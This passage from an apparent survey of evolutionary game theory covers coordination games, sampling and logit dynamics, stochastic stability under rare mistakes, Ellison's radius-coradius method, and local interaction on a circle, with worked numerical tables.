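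About 30 percent of pairs fail to coordinate in this state. The average payoff is 3.07, slightly more than at all-A. But A-players earn only 2.18 while B-players earn 3.27, so the state is not a Nash equilibrium, and people with small samples have good reason to gather more information. Arigapudi and colleagues give two reasons they might not. Inexperienced people may keep arriving, as first-time buyers do in the housing market, or people may wrongly believe a small sample is representative. The first reason seems stronger for choices people make repeatedly, since someone who keeps earning a third less than others would probably notice.

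Miscoordination can be much more common when the two sides of a market prefer different outcomes. In one example with strongly opposed preferences, half of each side observes three people and the other half observes a thousand. Arigapudi and colleagues find a stable state there in which 65 percent of pairs fail to coordinate. In the running game, by contrast, all-A is stable whenever some people observe more than one other person.

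People may apply a rule other than best response to their samples. *Consensus times for monotone aggregation dynamics* (2026) reports that Heller and Arigapudi recently studied all rules under which seeing more A-players never makes a person less likely to choose A. The only rule that fails their stability test is copying one particular member of the sample, as people do when they observe only one person.

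### Small samples and noisy choices

People may also respond imperfectly to what they see. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, combines samples with logit choice, a rule under which people usually choose the strategy that looks better but sometimes choose the other, especially if the payoffs are close. If A's estimated payoff exceeds B's by d, a person chooses A with probability

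1/(1 + e^(−d/η)),

where η measures the noise. A sampling logit equilibrium is a state in which the resulting choices reproduce the current shares.

Osawa proves that, in a coordination game with two strategies, this equilibrium is unique and attracts every starting point at every level of noise if and only if the critical mass is at most 1/n. It approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise goes to zero. In the running game, the condition holds for samples of one or two.

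Suppose each person observes a sample of n = 2 players and the noise level is η = 0.5. People who see one A-player and one B-player choose A 73 percent of the time, and those who see two B-players choose A about 2 percent of the time. In the only equilibrium, 99.5 percent of the population plays A. With twice as much noise, the share is 85 percent. If η were 0.5 but people observed the whole population, a state with only about 2 percent A-players would also be stable, so the population leaves B because the sample is small.

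Osawa attributes this to an asymmetry in how people react to sampling errors. When few people play A, a sample with too many A-players raises the chance of choosing A by more than a sample with too few lowers it. The errors don't cancel out, so A spreads even while it is still the worse choice. With samples of three or more, the running game has three equilibria once the noise is low enough, and the starting point again determines whether most people end up playing A or B.

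## Rare mistakes and the equilibrium they select

In an infinite population, independent mistakes average out. If everyone means to play B but errs with probability 1 percent, exactly 1 percent of the population plays A in any period, and B remains the best response. In a finite population the number of mistakes fluctuates, so there is a tiny chance that 40 percent of people err in the same period. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, built a theory of equilibrium selection on this chance.

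### A finite population that makes mistakes

Their model has N people, each equally likely to meet any of the others, which economists call uniform matching. In the version that Weidenholzer presents, each person has some chance of revising her strategy each period, and if she does, she chooses a best response to what the others currently play. Each person also makes a mistake with a small probability ε per period, playing the strategy the rule does not prescribe. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, suggests several reasons for such mistakes. People may experiment, newcomers may not know the convention, and anyone can misjudge a situation.

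Without mistakes, a population that reaches all-A or all-B stays there forever. Mistakes can move it from any state to any other in a single period. The chance that all 101 members of an all-B population err at once and switch to A is ε^101, which is tiny but positive.

The next state depends only on the current one and on chance, so the process is a Markov chain. When such a chain can move between any two states, the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed number that doesn't depend on where it started. These shares form the stationary distribution.

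A simplified case shows why the starting point stops mattering. Suppose a population leaves all-B with probability 1 in 1,000 per period and all-A with probability 1 in 100,000, and that the time it spends in between is negligible. Over a long history it leaves the two states about equally often, so it spends about 100 times as long at all-A, or 99 percent of the time, even if it began at all-B.

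As ε goes to zero, departures from both states become rarer, but usually at different rates. If the chance of leaving all-B shrinks like ε² and the chance of leaving all-A like ε³, the share of time spent at all-B shrinks roughly like ε. States that keep a positive share of time in this limit are called stochastically stable states, or long-run equilibria, and all-A is the only one in this example.

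Mailath points out that this prediction depends on the order of two limits. Time goes to infinity first, and then the probability of a mistake goes to zero. If the order were reversed, mistakes would disappear before they could affect play, and the starting point would determine the outcome, as it does under best-response dynamics.

### Forty mistakes against sixty

In the running game with a population of 101, each person faces 100 others. If everyone is playing B and 39 people switch to A by mistake, the others earn 2.44 from B and would earn 2.39 from A, so they stay with B, and the 39 switch back when they revise. With 40 mistakes, the 40 see only 39 other A-players and would still rather return to B, but the remaining B-players earn 2.4 from either strategy, so one of them may choose A. The other B-players then see 41 A-players and strictly prefer A. If enough of them revise before the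 40 do, the whole population moves to all-A.

Leaving all-A takes more mistakes. After 59 mistakes, 42 people still play A and each sees 41 others playing A, so A is still better and everyone returns to it. An A-player becomes indifferent only after 60 mistakes, when they see 40 others playing A.

Each additional mistake needed to leave an equilibrium multiplies the probability of leaving by ε. The chance of leaving all-B is therefore of order ε^40 and the chance of leaving all-A of order ε^60, so the population spends about ε^20 times as long at all-B as at all-A. For ε = 0.01, this ratio is 10^(−40), apart from a constant factor. Rare mistakes therefore select all-A, where everyone earns 3, even though everyone would earn 4 at all-B.

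In a population of any size N, moving from all-B to all-A takes (N − 1)q* mistakes and moving back takes (N − 1)(1 − q*), both rounded up. Mailath and his co-authors concluded that the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only stochastically stable state once the population is large enough. The size condition matters only for very small groups. Among four people, rounding gives two mistakes in either direction, so neither equilibrium has an advantage.

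Payoffs affect the result only through the critical mass. The learning rule hardly matters, because every rule that makes the more successful strategy more common has the same two basins of attraction. As Mailath notes, this holds only for symmetric games with two strategies. In larger games, the details of learning can change which equilibrium the mistakes select.

Mistakes can also favour the efficient equilibrium. Mailath returns to his team of workers, where low effort always earns 3, and lets high effort earn 8 if everyone else on the team works hard and 0 otherwise. In teams of two, high effort is the better choice when more than 37.5 percent of the workforce chooses it, so mistakes select it. In teams of three, both colleagues have to work hard, so the threshold rises to 61 percent and mistakes select low effort. In teams of ten, the threshold is 90 percent. A larger team gains just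 as much from cooperating but is more likely to include somebody who doesn't.

### Young's record of past play

Peyton Young published a related model in the same year. In Weidenholzer's summary, people belong to separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and in each period one randomly chosen member of each group plays. Each player's only information about the rest of the population is a random sample of what happened in a fixed number of recent meetings. Players usually choose a best response to their sample but occasionally make a mistake.

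Young proves that every stochastically stable state in this model is a convention, as Bokrantz explains in an essay on the model. In games with two strategies for each player, the record eventually shows the risk-dominant convention almost all the time. Mailath, Kandori and Rob reach the same conclusion, but Young's argument differs because a mistake in this model stays in the record after the player who made it has left the game.

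Suppose buyers and sellers each sample 10 of the last 20 meetings, and everyone in those 20 played B. Four sellers in a row then play A by mistake. For the next 17 meetings, any buyer may draw a sample that contains all four mistakes, which leaves her indifferent between A and B, so she may choose A. Once four buyers have chosen A, sellers who sample those choices can choose A too, and A can fill the record without another mistake. Moving from all-A back to all-B takes six mistakes.

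The numbers four and six are 40 and 60 percent of the sample, so they don't depend on the size of the population. For ε = 0.01, the waiting time is of order 10^8 meetings, whether the market has a hundred members or a million. With samples of 100, the counts would rise to 40 and 60. Young's process can therefore be much faster, but only if the whole population draws on one short record. That condition might fit a market with published prices better than a country in which people learn from their own encounters.

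### The radius and the coradius

With two strategies, comparing two numbers is enough to find the equilibrium that rare mistakes select, but with more strategies a population may have many stable states and many routes between them. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…* (Ellison, 2000) introduced a method that often identifies the selected equilibrium quickly.

The radius of a state, R, is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius, CR, is the smallest number of mistakes that is enough to bring the population to the state from every other starting point. The same definitions apply to a set of states, such as a cycle. If R is greater than CR, the state is the only stochastically stable one. In the running game with 101 people, all-A has a radius of 60 and a coradius of 40.

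*Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) follows Ellison's proof closely. We can describe the proof's main steps with all-A as the state in question and all-B as the alternative.

The proof first bounds the average time the population takes to reach all-A. From any other state, some path leads there within a fixed number of periods, T, and needs at most CR mistakes. The chance that the population follows such a path during the next T periods is at least cε^CR, where c is a positive constant. If it doesn't reach all-A in that time, the same bound applies to the following T periods, starting from its new state. The average waiting time is therefore at most T/(cε^CR).

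A population at all-A always returns there if it makes fewer than R mistakes. Each time it is at all-A, the chance that it leaves the basin before coming back is therefore at most Cε^R, where C is another constant. On average, it spends at least 1/(Cε^R) periods at all-A before it escapes.

We can divide history into rounds, each beginning when the population reaches all-A from all-B and ending when it next does so. In an average round, the population spends time of order at most ε^(−CR) at all-B and at least ε^(−R) at all-A, so the ratio of time at all-B to time at all-A is at most a constant times ε^(R − CR). If R is greater than CR, this ratio goes to zero with ε, so all-B has no weight in the limit. The same argument works for every other state outside all-A.

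The theorem gives a short proof that, in a sufficiently large population, the state in which everyone plays a ½-dominant strategy is the unique long-run equilibrium, however many other strategies the game has. Such a strategy is strictly better than any other when exactly half of one's opponents play it, so a share slightly below one half is also enough to make everyone adopt it. Its coradius is therefore less than half the population. Its radius is more than half, because people keep playing it until most of the others have abandoned it. Weidenholzer credits the general result to Maruta, Kandori and Rob, and Ellison.

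The method also works in some games without a ½-dominant strategy. One is Young's three-strategy game, in which small samples without mistakes led to the efficient strategy 3. Strategy 1 earns 6, 0 and 0 against strategies 1, 2 and 3 respectively, strategy 2 earns 5, 7 and 5, and strategy 3 earns 0, 5 and 8. The smallest numbers of mistakes that upset each convention in a population of 101 are as follows.

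| Convention | Mistakes needed | Strategy played by mistake | Where the population can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-1 | 13 | 2 | all-2 |
| all-2 | 40 | 3 | all-3 |
| all-3 | 38 | 1 | all-2 |

All-2 has a radius of 40 and a coradius of 38, so mistakes select it, although people earn 7 there and would earn 8 at all-3. This happens because of strategy 1, even though almost nobody plays it in the long run. When 38 people at all-3 switch to strategy 1 by mistake, strategy 3 earns only 4.96 on average, while strategy 2 earns 5 (last row). If people at all-3 could only switch to strategy 2 by mistake, it would take 60 mistakes to upset all-3, and mistakes would select this efficient convention.

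A weakness of this approach is that the equilibrium it selects depends on which mistakes are possible and how often people make them. Bergin and Lipman proved that mistakes can select any strict equilibrium if their probability varies suitably from one state to another.

### When change can happen in steps

The coradius can exaggerate how hard a state is to reach. Suppose two separate villages of 101 people each play the running game among themselves, and both are at all-B. Moving both to all-A takes 80 mistakes, so the state in which both play A has a coradius of 80. Its radius is 60, because 60 mistakes in either village can upset it. Comparing R and CR therefore doesn't show which state prevails, even though the villages don't affect each other and mistakes select all-A in each.

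The 80 mistakes need not occur together. Once 40 mistakes have moved one village to all-A, it can stay there until 40 mistakes occur in the other. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate stable state from the number of mistakes along the path. Here the state with one village at all-A has a radius of 40, so the modified coradius is 80 − 40 = 40. The theorem still holds with the modified coradius in place of the coradius, and because 40 is less than 60, it implies that all-A is selected in both villages.

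Ellison illustrates the idea with a mouse evolving into a bat, an example Weidenholzer retells. Suppose the change requires two mutations, the first of which produces a flap of skin. If each mutation has a 1 in 100 chance per period and a creature with only the flap cannot survive, both must occur at once, which takes 10,000 periods on average. If the creature can survive until the second mutation arrives, the change takes about 200 periods.

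In the running example with a single population and uniform matching, the population cannot settle in any state between all-B and all-A. Steps of this kind are therefore unavailable, and the modified coradius equals the coradius.

### How long the population waits

The first part of Ellison's proof also shows that the average time until the population first reaches the selected state is at most of order ε^(−CR*), where CR* is the modified coradius. In the running game with N people and uniform matching, CR* is 0.4(N − 1), rounded up. For N = 101 and ε = 0.01, the bound is of order 0.01^(−40) = 10^80 periods.

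This figure leaves out large constants. There are about 2 × 10^28 ways to choose which 40 of the 101 people make a mistake, so a period with at least 40 mistakes comes far more often than once in 10^80 periods. The next table gives the average wait at all-B until enough people make a mistake in the same period, when ε is 0.01.

| Population | Mistakes from all-B to all-A | Mistakes from all-A to all-B | Average wait at all-B |
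|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 700 periods |
| 11 | 4 | 6 | 320,000 periods |
| 21 | 8 | 12 | 55 billion periods |
| 101 | 40 | 60 | 8 × 10^51 periods |
| 1,001 | 400 | 600 | about 10^512 periods |

The wait can be shorter when people revise rarely, because their mistakes accumulate. If a tenth of the population revises in each period, a mistake lasts about ten periods, and near all-B around 8 percent of people are playing A by mistake at any time. At least 40 of the 101 people play A at once in about one period in 6 × 10^16. At one period per second, that is still a wait of about two billion years.

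More frequent mistakes also shorten the wait, but they make the prediction less clear. If people err one time in five, at least 40 people in a population of 101 at all-B will err simultaneously about once in 200,000 periods. But at that error rate, about a fifth of the population is playing the wrong strategy at any moment, so it hardly has a convention. A larger population also cancels the gain. With 1,001 people and the same error rate, the wait is about 5 × 10^46 periods. According to Norman, one of the early criticisms of such models was that they select an equilibrium only when mistakes are very rare, and transitions then take unacceptably long.

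### Why history decides in large populations

Before he developed the general theorem, Ellison argued in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that describing play over a finite period requires knowing how fast the process converges. In a large population with uniform matching, it converges so slowly that historical factors largely determine what people do. If 35 percent of a population of 101 start by playing A, nearly everyone will play B within a few rounds of revision and will continue to do so for any period of practical interest. If 45 percent start by playing A, nearly everyone will play A just as quickly.

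Mailath, Kandori and Rob had recognised the problem. Weidenholzer repeats their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient. So many people use it that independent experiments by individuals are very unlikely to replace it within a reasonable time, whatever the long-run distribution is.

Sandholm proposes testing all such predictions by whether they become meaningful on a human time scale. In particular, a population that begins at the wrong convention should switch within a reasonable time. Uniform matching with rare mistakes fails this test because the wait grows exponentially with population size. Sandholm concludes that even in moderately large populations, the best prediction is whichever convention people played first. He raises the same objection to models in which costless messages lead to efficiency, since they too rely on many people drifting in the same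 direction by chance.

Because of this slowness, a large population that has reached the efficient equilibrium, all-B, can expect to keep it, even though all-A is the only stochastically stable state. But a population at all-A is no more likely to leave, and even if payoffs changed so that mistakes selected all-B, the switch could take longer than a lifetime. The number of mistakes required to switch grows with the population because each person responds to everyone else, so a few people trying something new barely change what anyone observes.

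## Ellison's model: players who meet only their neighbours

Ellison argued in 1993 that the number of people each person meets determines whether mistakes can matter within a reasonable time, because someone who deals with only two people will notice at once if either tries something new. When people interact with small sets of neighbours, it is more plausible that mistakes and best responses, rather than history, determine what a large population does.

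Ellison places N people around a circle. Each person is equally likely to meet any of the k people nearest to her on the left and the k nearest on the right, and she never meets anyone else. She uses the same strategy against all 2k of them, and when she revises it, she chooses a best response to what they currently play. Weidenholzer notes that the circle comes from Thomas Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods. Its important feature is that neighbourhoods overlap. If Anna meets Ben and Ben meets Carla, a change of strategy can spread from Anna to Carla even though the two never meet.

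### One neighbour on each side

When k is 1, a player of the running game faces one of three situations.

| Neighbours who play A | A earns | B earns | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 4 | B |
| one | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| both | 3 | 0 | A |

A player does better by choosing A if at least one neighbour plays A, because each player meets only two neighbours and A is the better reply when half of them play A.

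Suppose everyone plays B and Anna switches to A by mistake. Both of her neighbours now have one A-neighbour and would prefer A. Anna has none and would prefer to go back to B. If people revise one at a time in random order, the outcome depends on which of these three revises first. With probability one third it is Anna, and the mistake disappears. With probability two thirds it is one of her neighbours, who joins her in playing A. Each of the two then has an A-neighbour, so neither will go back. The people on either side of the pair now have an A-neighbour too, so they switch when they revise. Then the people next to them switch, and so on until everyone plays A. This spread of a strategy from a small group to everyone by best responses alone is called contagion.

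B cannot spread in this way. If one player plays B by mistake while everyone else plays A, each of her neighbours still has another neighbour who plays A, and so keeps playing A. Even a long row of B-players shrinks, because the player at each end has an A-neighbour and will switch to A.

The starting point therefore matters much less than it does under uniform matching, where a population with 1 percent A-players moves to all-B. Suppose ten A-players are scattered far apart among a thousand people on the circle. Each fails to attract a neighbour with probability one third, so the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 59,000. Otherwise the population reaches all-A without any player making a mistake.

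### When everyone revises at once

The example so far has assumed that Anna's mistake can last long enough for a neighbour to copy it. A process has inertia if people sometimes keep their current strategy for a while, whether or not it is still the best response. Weidenholzer (2010) assumes inertia in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, whereas Ellison's players all adjust in every round.

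Without inertia, Anna's two neighbours switch to A in the next period, while Anna switches back to B. One period later, Anna returns to A because both her neighbours have just played it, her neighbours go back to B, and the people two places away from her switch to A. The A-players spread outwards, but they occupy only every other place.

What happens next depends on whether N is odd or even. On a circle of 101, the two ends of the pattern meet on the far side after 50 periods, leaving two A-players next to each other. That pair keeps playing A, and A spreads from it to fill the gaps until everyone plays A after 100 periods. On a circle of 100, the ends meet with no two A-players adjacent. From then on, the players in odd and even places take turns playing A. Everybody mismatches with both neighbours in every period, so A-players earn 2 and B-players earn 0. The average payoff is 1, far below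 what either equilibrium gives.

With more neighbours, a small group can keep switching between A and B. Suppose k is 2 and only two adjacent people play A. The person on each side of the pair then switches to A while the pair switches to B, and in the following period all four switch back. They repeat this cycle indefinitely without changing what anyone else plays.

A single mistake can end such a cycle. In the alternating pattern, one person who plays A by mistake creates a row of three A-players, and A then takes over. In the blinking example, one more A-player next to the pair makes a row of three, which also spreads. Since the population can stay in the cycle until the extra mistake occurs, the cycle is an intermediate step of the kind that Ellison's modified coradius accounts for, and it does not change the order of the waiting time. Weidenholzer notes that dropping inertia leaves his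 results qualitatively the same. Durieu and Solal showed that the cycles also disappear if each person observes only a random part of her neighbourhood.

### Any number of neighbours

The general argument compares the number of mistakes needed to reach all-A with the number needed to leave it. Weidenholzer's proof follows Ellison's and assumes inertia.

If k adjacent people play A, the person just outside this row has all k of them among her 2k neighbours, so half the people she meets play A. Because all-A is risk-dominant, she prefers A. Once she has switched, the next person along also has k A-neighbours, and so on. With inertia, there is a positive probability that the original k people keep playing A until enough others have joined. So k mistakes are enough to reach all-A from any other state.

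A row of k + 1 adjacent players who all play A can grow but never shrink. Each member has the other k as neighbours, so at least half her neighbours play A whatever the rest of the circle does, and she never wants to switch.

This also gives a lower bound on the number of mistakes needed to leave all-A. If some row of k + 1 people has no mistakes, those people will keep playing A and everyone else will eventually return to A. The population can therefore leave all-A for good only if every such row contains at least one mistake. A circle of N people has N rows of k + 1, one starting at each person, and each mistake falls in k + 1 of them, so at least N/(k + 1) mistakes are necessary.

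If N is larger than (k + 1)², then N/(k + 1) is larger than k + 1, and therefore larger than k, the number of mistakes that lead to all-A. By the radius-coradius theorem, all-A is then the only stochastically stable state. The condition requires more than 4 people when k is 1, more than 36 when k is 5 and more than 121 when k is 10. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the argument uses only the fact that A is the better reply to even odds.

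In the running game, A needs a share of only 40 percent of a player's neighbours, so 0.8k mistakes, rounded up, can start the switch. When k is 6, a row of five mistakes is enough, because five of twelve neighbours is about 42 percent. The next table gives the counts for 101 people.

| Neighbours on each side | Mistakes that can lead to all-A | Mistakes needed to leave all-A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51 |
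| 2 | 2 | at least 34 |
| 5 | 4 | at least 17 |
| 9 | 8 | at least 11 |
| everyone meets everyone | 40 | 60 |

Both counts grow in proportion to the population under uniform matching, but on the circle only the count in the last column does. The gap between the two therefore widens as the circle grows, while the switch to all-A gets no harder.

Contagion can occur without a sharp boundary between neighbours and strangers. Weidenholzer mentions a version in which anyone can meet anyone, but the chance halves with each additional place between them. On a large circle, a row of four A-players still spreads in the running game. The person next to the row meets one of its members 47 percent of the time, and each person at an end of the row meets another member 44 percent of the time, both above the critical mass.

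### How long the switch takes

Since k mistakes are enough to reach all-A, the waiting time is at most of order ε^(−k), a bound that does not depend on N. Under uniform matching, the waiting time is of order ε^(−0.4(N − 1)). With 101 people and an error rate of 1 percent, that is 10^80, while the bound on the circle is of order 100 when k is 1 and 10,000 when k is 2.

Suppose again that everyone revises in every period and errs with probability 1 percent. If k + 1 people in a row all play A by mistake in the same period, A is certain to spread. The table shows the average wait, starting from all-B, for such a row or, under uniform matching, for 40 percent of the others to err at once.

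| Who meets whom | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|
| one neighbour on each side | 100 periods | 11 periods |
| two on each side | 10,000 periods | 1,000 periods |
| three on each side | 1 million periods | 100,000 periods |
| everyone meets everyone | 8 × 10^51 periods | about 10^512 periods |

A larger circle shortens the wait for the first row of A players, because there are more places where one can begin. In these examples each end of the row then advances by one place per period, so A takes about 50 periods to spread round a circle of 101 players and about 500 for 1,001, or fewer if other rows appear in the meantime.

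In a very large circle they do appear, so nobody has to wait for A to spread from the far side. Suppose k is 1, people revise one at a time, and one revision in a hundred is a mistake. Let one unit of time be the average wait between a person's revisions. Starting from all-B, about half the population plays A after 10 units and about 95 percent after 21. These figures are nearly the same for a thousand people and for a million. If people reconsider their choice once a month, A reaches 95 percent in less than two years.

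The advantage depends on neighbourhoods being very small. If players have ten neighbours on each side, A becomes attractive to a player only when at least eight of her twenty neighbours play it. On a circle of 1,001 players, with an error rate of 1 percent and everyone revising every period, this happens to someone at most once in about 90 million periods. That is far faster than under uniform matching, but still too slow for most purposes. Ellison's argument therefore applies best to choices that depend on a few close contacts, such as a shared file format, and less well to choices such as a currency, which people must use with many others.

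### A quick way to lower payoffs

In the running game, players on the circle quickly reach the equilibrium where everyone earns 3, although they could all earn 4. The loss occurs where the two strategies meet. When k is 1, a B-player at the end of a row of B-players earns 2 and would earn 2.5 by playing A. If she switches, she gains 0.5 and so does her A-neighbour, whose average rises from 2.5 to 3. But her B-neighbour's average falls from 4 to 2. The three together lose 1, and the B-neighbour is now at the end of the row and faces the same choice.

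Under uniform matching, slow learning kept a large population at all-B. On the circle, the population in the example above leaves all-B within a couple of years and will practically never return. Someone who cares about efficiency therefore has reason to prefer uniform matching if the population starts at all-B, though under either process a population that starts at all-A is unlikely to reach all-B.

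Interaction on the circle speeds up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not it is efficient. If B earned 6 instead of 4 against another B-player, the critical mass would be 57 percent. A person with one neighbour of each kind would then earn 3 from B and 2.5 from A, so B would spread from a single mistake, as A does now.

### Mistakes that are rarer when people are satisfied

The counts so far depend on the assumption that people make mistakes equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that this is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of mistakes as experiments, because people presumably experiment less when they are doing well. In their main example, which has the same critical mass as the running game, everyone at the efficient equilibrium gets the highest payoff available and so seems to have no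 reason to try something else.

Suppose that people in the running game err with probability ε when A is the best response, but only with probability ε² when B is. In a uniformly matched population of 101, leaving all-B still takes 40 mistakes, but each is now as unlikely as two ordinary ones, so the chance of leaving is of order ε^80. The chance of leaving all-A is of order ε^60, so mistakes select the efficient equilibrium, all-B. If the error rate near all-B is ε^α, the exponents are 40α and 60, and the selection reverses when α is greater than 1.5. Bergin and Lipman find the same threshold for large populations in their example.

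The two mistake rates must fall at different speeds to reverse the selection as ε goes to zero; a fixed ratio between them is not enough. If people at all-B make half as many mistakes, the chance of 40 simultaneous mistakes shrinks by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. But for ε = 0.01, the population spent about 10^40 times as long at all-A as at all-B before this change, and that ratio grows as ε goes to zero.

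In practice, though, error rates do not go to zero, so the effect of a multiple is harder to distinguish from that of an exponent. When ε is 0.01, ε^1.5 is 0.001, so it is enough for people at all-B to err less than a tenth as often as people at all-A. That does not seem far-fetched for a population content with its convention.

Without mistakes, the running game's population could rest at all-A or at all-B. Bergin and Lipman's general theorem shows that for any probabilities assigned to these two outcomes, say 70 and 30 percent, there are arbitrarily small error rates that bring the population's long-run behaviour as close as we like to those probabilities. The same holds for any finite process of this kind and for almost any way in which mistakes might affect behaviour.

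When there are two equilibria, the idea behind the proof is to fix the sum of the two error rates at some tiny number and vary how it is divided between all-A and all-B. If the error rate at all-B is zero, a population that reaches all-B can never leave, so it spends all its time there in the long run. Likewise, if the error rate at all-A is zero, it spends all its time at all-A. As we shift the sum from all-A to all-B, the long-run share of time at all-A changes continuously from 0 to 1, so it takes every value in between. With more than two stable states, the proof uses a fixed-point theorem to reach the same conclusion.

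Bergin and Lipman object to what they call the "model-less" approach, which adds mistakes without explaining where they come from, but they do not conclude that mistakes are irrelevant. Different explanations give different results. People may miscalculate more often in complicated situations, or they may experiment less as they gain experience. Lawrence Blume found that if the error rate in a state falls quickly with the number of past visits, several long-run outcomes are again possible. Which one occurs depends on history, because the convention people use most in the early years becomes hard to leave.

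One reply is to provide the missing explanation, as Van Damme and Weibull did in 1998. They assumed that people can reduce their error rate at some cost, and weigh this cost against what a mistake would lose them. In the running game, a person at all-A loses 3 by playing B, while a person at all-B loses only 2 by playing A. People are therefore more careful at all-A, which makes all-A even harder to leave. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result arises because people consider payoff losses when they choose their error rates, and that the cost of reducing errors is not essential to it.

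This reply and the original objection both seem plausible, but they push the selection in opposite directions. People at all-B make few mistakes because they are satisfied with earning 4, while people at all-A make few mistakes because they stand to lose 3 and so are careful. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

### Why the circle is less sensitive

The other reply requires no explanation of mistakes. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, show that when players interact locally, for any given way in which error rates vary between states, mistakes select only the risk-dominant equilibrium once the population is large enough.

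On the circle, if mistakes at all-B have probability ε², the k mistakes that lead to all-A count as 2k ordinary ones, while leaving all-A still takes at least N/(k + 1). With two neighbours on each side, reaching all-A therefore takes the equivalent of 4 ordinary mistakes, and leaving it takes at least 34 with 101 people and at least 334 with 1,001. Under uniform matching, a larger population would not have helped, because both counts, 0.8N and 0.6N, grow in proportion to N.

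Lee and colleagues attribute their result to contagion and cohesion. With contagion, few mistakes are needed to reach all-A. Cohesion means that groups of A-players support one another, so mistakes in one part of the circle don't weaken A elsewhere.

Their theorem is consistent with Bergin and Lipman's because the two hold different things fixed. Bergin and Lipman fix the population and look for error rates that reverse the selection. Such rates also exist on the circle, but they have to be extreme. On a circle of 101 players with k = 1, a single mistake can lead from all-B to all-A, while leaving all-A takes 51, so the error rate at all-B would have to be lower than ε^51. For ε = 0.01 that is 10^(−102), whereas under uniform matching any rate below 0.001 was enough.

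The speed of convergence is less robust than the selection of the equilibrium. If people at all-B err with probability ε², the waiting time is of order ε^(−2k) instead of ε^(−k). With k = 2 and ε = 0.01, it rises from 10,000 to 100 million periods. The waiting time still doesn't depend on the population size, but a contented population may keep the efficient equilibrium for a very long time, even on the circle.

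### Adding a strategy that nobody should play

Kim and Wong (2010) raise a different objection in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*. They prove that mistakes can select any strict equilibrium of a symmetric game if we add one suitable strategy that is worse than all the original ones whatever the other players do. Such a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, but people can still play it by mistake, and a single such mistake can have a large effect on everyone else.

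Weidenholzer's survey adds such a strategy to the running game. Call it C, and let W be a large positive number.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A earns | 3 | 2 | −2W |
| B earns | 0 | 4 | −W |
| C earns | −3W | −3W | −3W |

Meeting a C-player is terrible for everybody, but worse for an A-player. Suppose W is 300, and one person out of 101 switches from A to C by mistake. Each of the others now faces 99 A-players and one C-player. On average A earns (297 − 600)/100 = −3.03 and B earns −300/100 = −3, so B is better. If the others revise before the C-player does, they all move to B, and she does too when she revises.

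One mistake is now enough to go from all-A to all-B, while leaving all-B still takes many. Under uniform matching, mistakes therefore select all-B, the efficient equilibrium, but its efficiency is not the reason. If C hurt B-players more than A-players, it would make all-A even easier to reach.

This example needs very large numbers. For one C-player to be enough in a population of N, W must exceed 3(N − 2), which is almost 3,000 for 1,001 people and almost 3 million for a million. At all-A with W = 300, someone who plays C gives up 903, while someone who plays B by mistake gives up only 3. If people make mistakes less often when they give up more by them, as in van Damme and Weibull's account, playing C should be far rarer than the other mistakes, and counting it as just one mistake is misleading. So an explanation of mistakes that answers Bergin and Lipman would also weaken Kim and Wong's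 objection.

On the circle, the objection is much weaker, even if all mistakes are equally likely. Let k be 1 and suppose one person at all-A switches to C. Her two neighbours each meet her half the time, so they switch to B if W is greater than 3. When she revises, both her neighbours play B, so she chooses B too. There are now three B-players in a row. The two at the ends each have one A-neighbour, so they go back to A, and then the person in the middle does too. A single mistake therefore cannot dislodge all-A on a circle of at least five people.

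For larger neighbourhoods, Weidenholzer considers the worst case, in which one C-player makes all her 2k neighbours abandon A. Each mistake then removes a row of 2k + 1 A-players. As before, A comes back if a row of k + 1 remains anywhere, so mistakes that eliminate A can be at most 3k + 1 places apart. Leaving all-A therefore takes at least N/(3k + 1) mistakes, while k are still enough to reach it. Mistakes still select all-A if N is larger than (k + 1)(3k + 1).

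| Neighbours on each side | Population that suffices in the original game | Population that suffices with any added dominated strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 4 | more than 8 |
| 2 | more than 9 | more than 21 |
| 5 | more than 36 | more than 96 |
| 10 | more than 121 | more than 341 |

On smaller circles, where each person meets a large part of the population, a dominated strategy can reverse the selection, as it does under uniform matching. The published version, *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2012), extends the positive result to people on a grid. On both the circle and the grid, the result requires interaction to be sufficiently local.

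### Where the circle and uniform matching disagree

The running game has the same selected equilibrium whether people meet everyone or only their neighbours. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, cites a theorem by Marcin Peski that all-A is stochastically stable on any network, not only the circle, when the game has two strategies and all mistakes are equally likely. The circle and uniform matching also lead to the same equilibrium in games with more than two strategies, provided the game has a ½-dominant strategy and the population is large enough. This is because the proof for the circle uses only the fact that such a strategy is the best reply when half of one's neighbours play it.

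Weidenholzer uses Young's three-strategy game to warn that the circle may do more than speed up what would happen under uniform matching. Economists therefore cannot safely use uniform matching to predict the outcome and bring in neighbours only to explain the waiting time. In Young's game, mistakes under uniform matching select strategy 2, although everyone would earn more if all played strategy 3.

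On a circle with one neighbour on each side, a player's best response depends on which two strategies she sees.

| Her neighbours play | 1 earns | 2 earns | 3 earns | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 6 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

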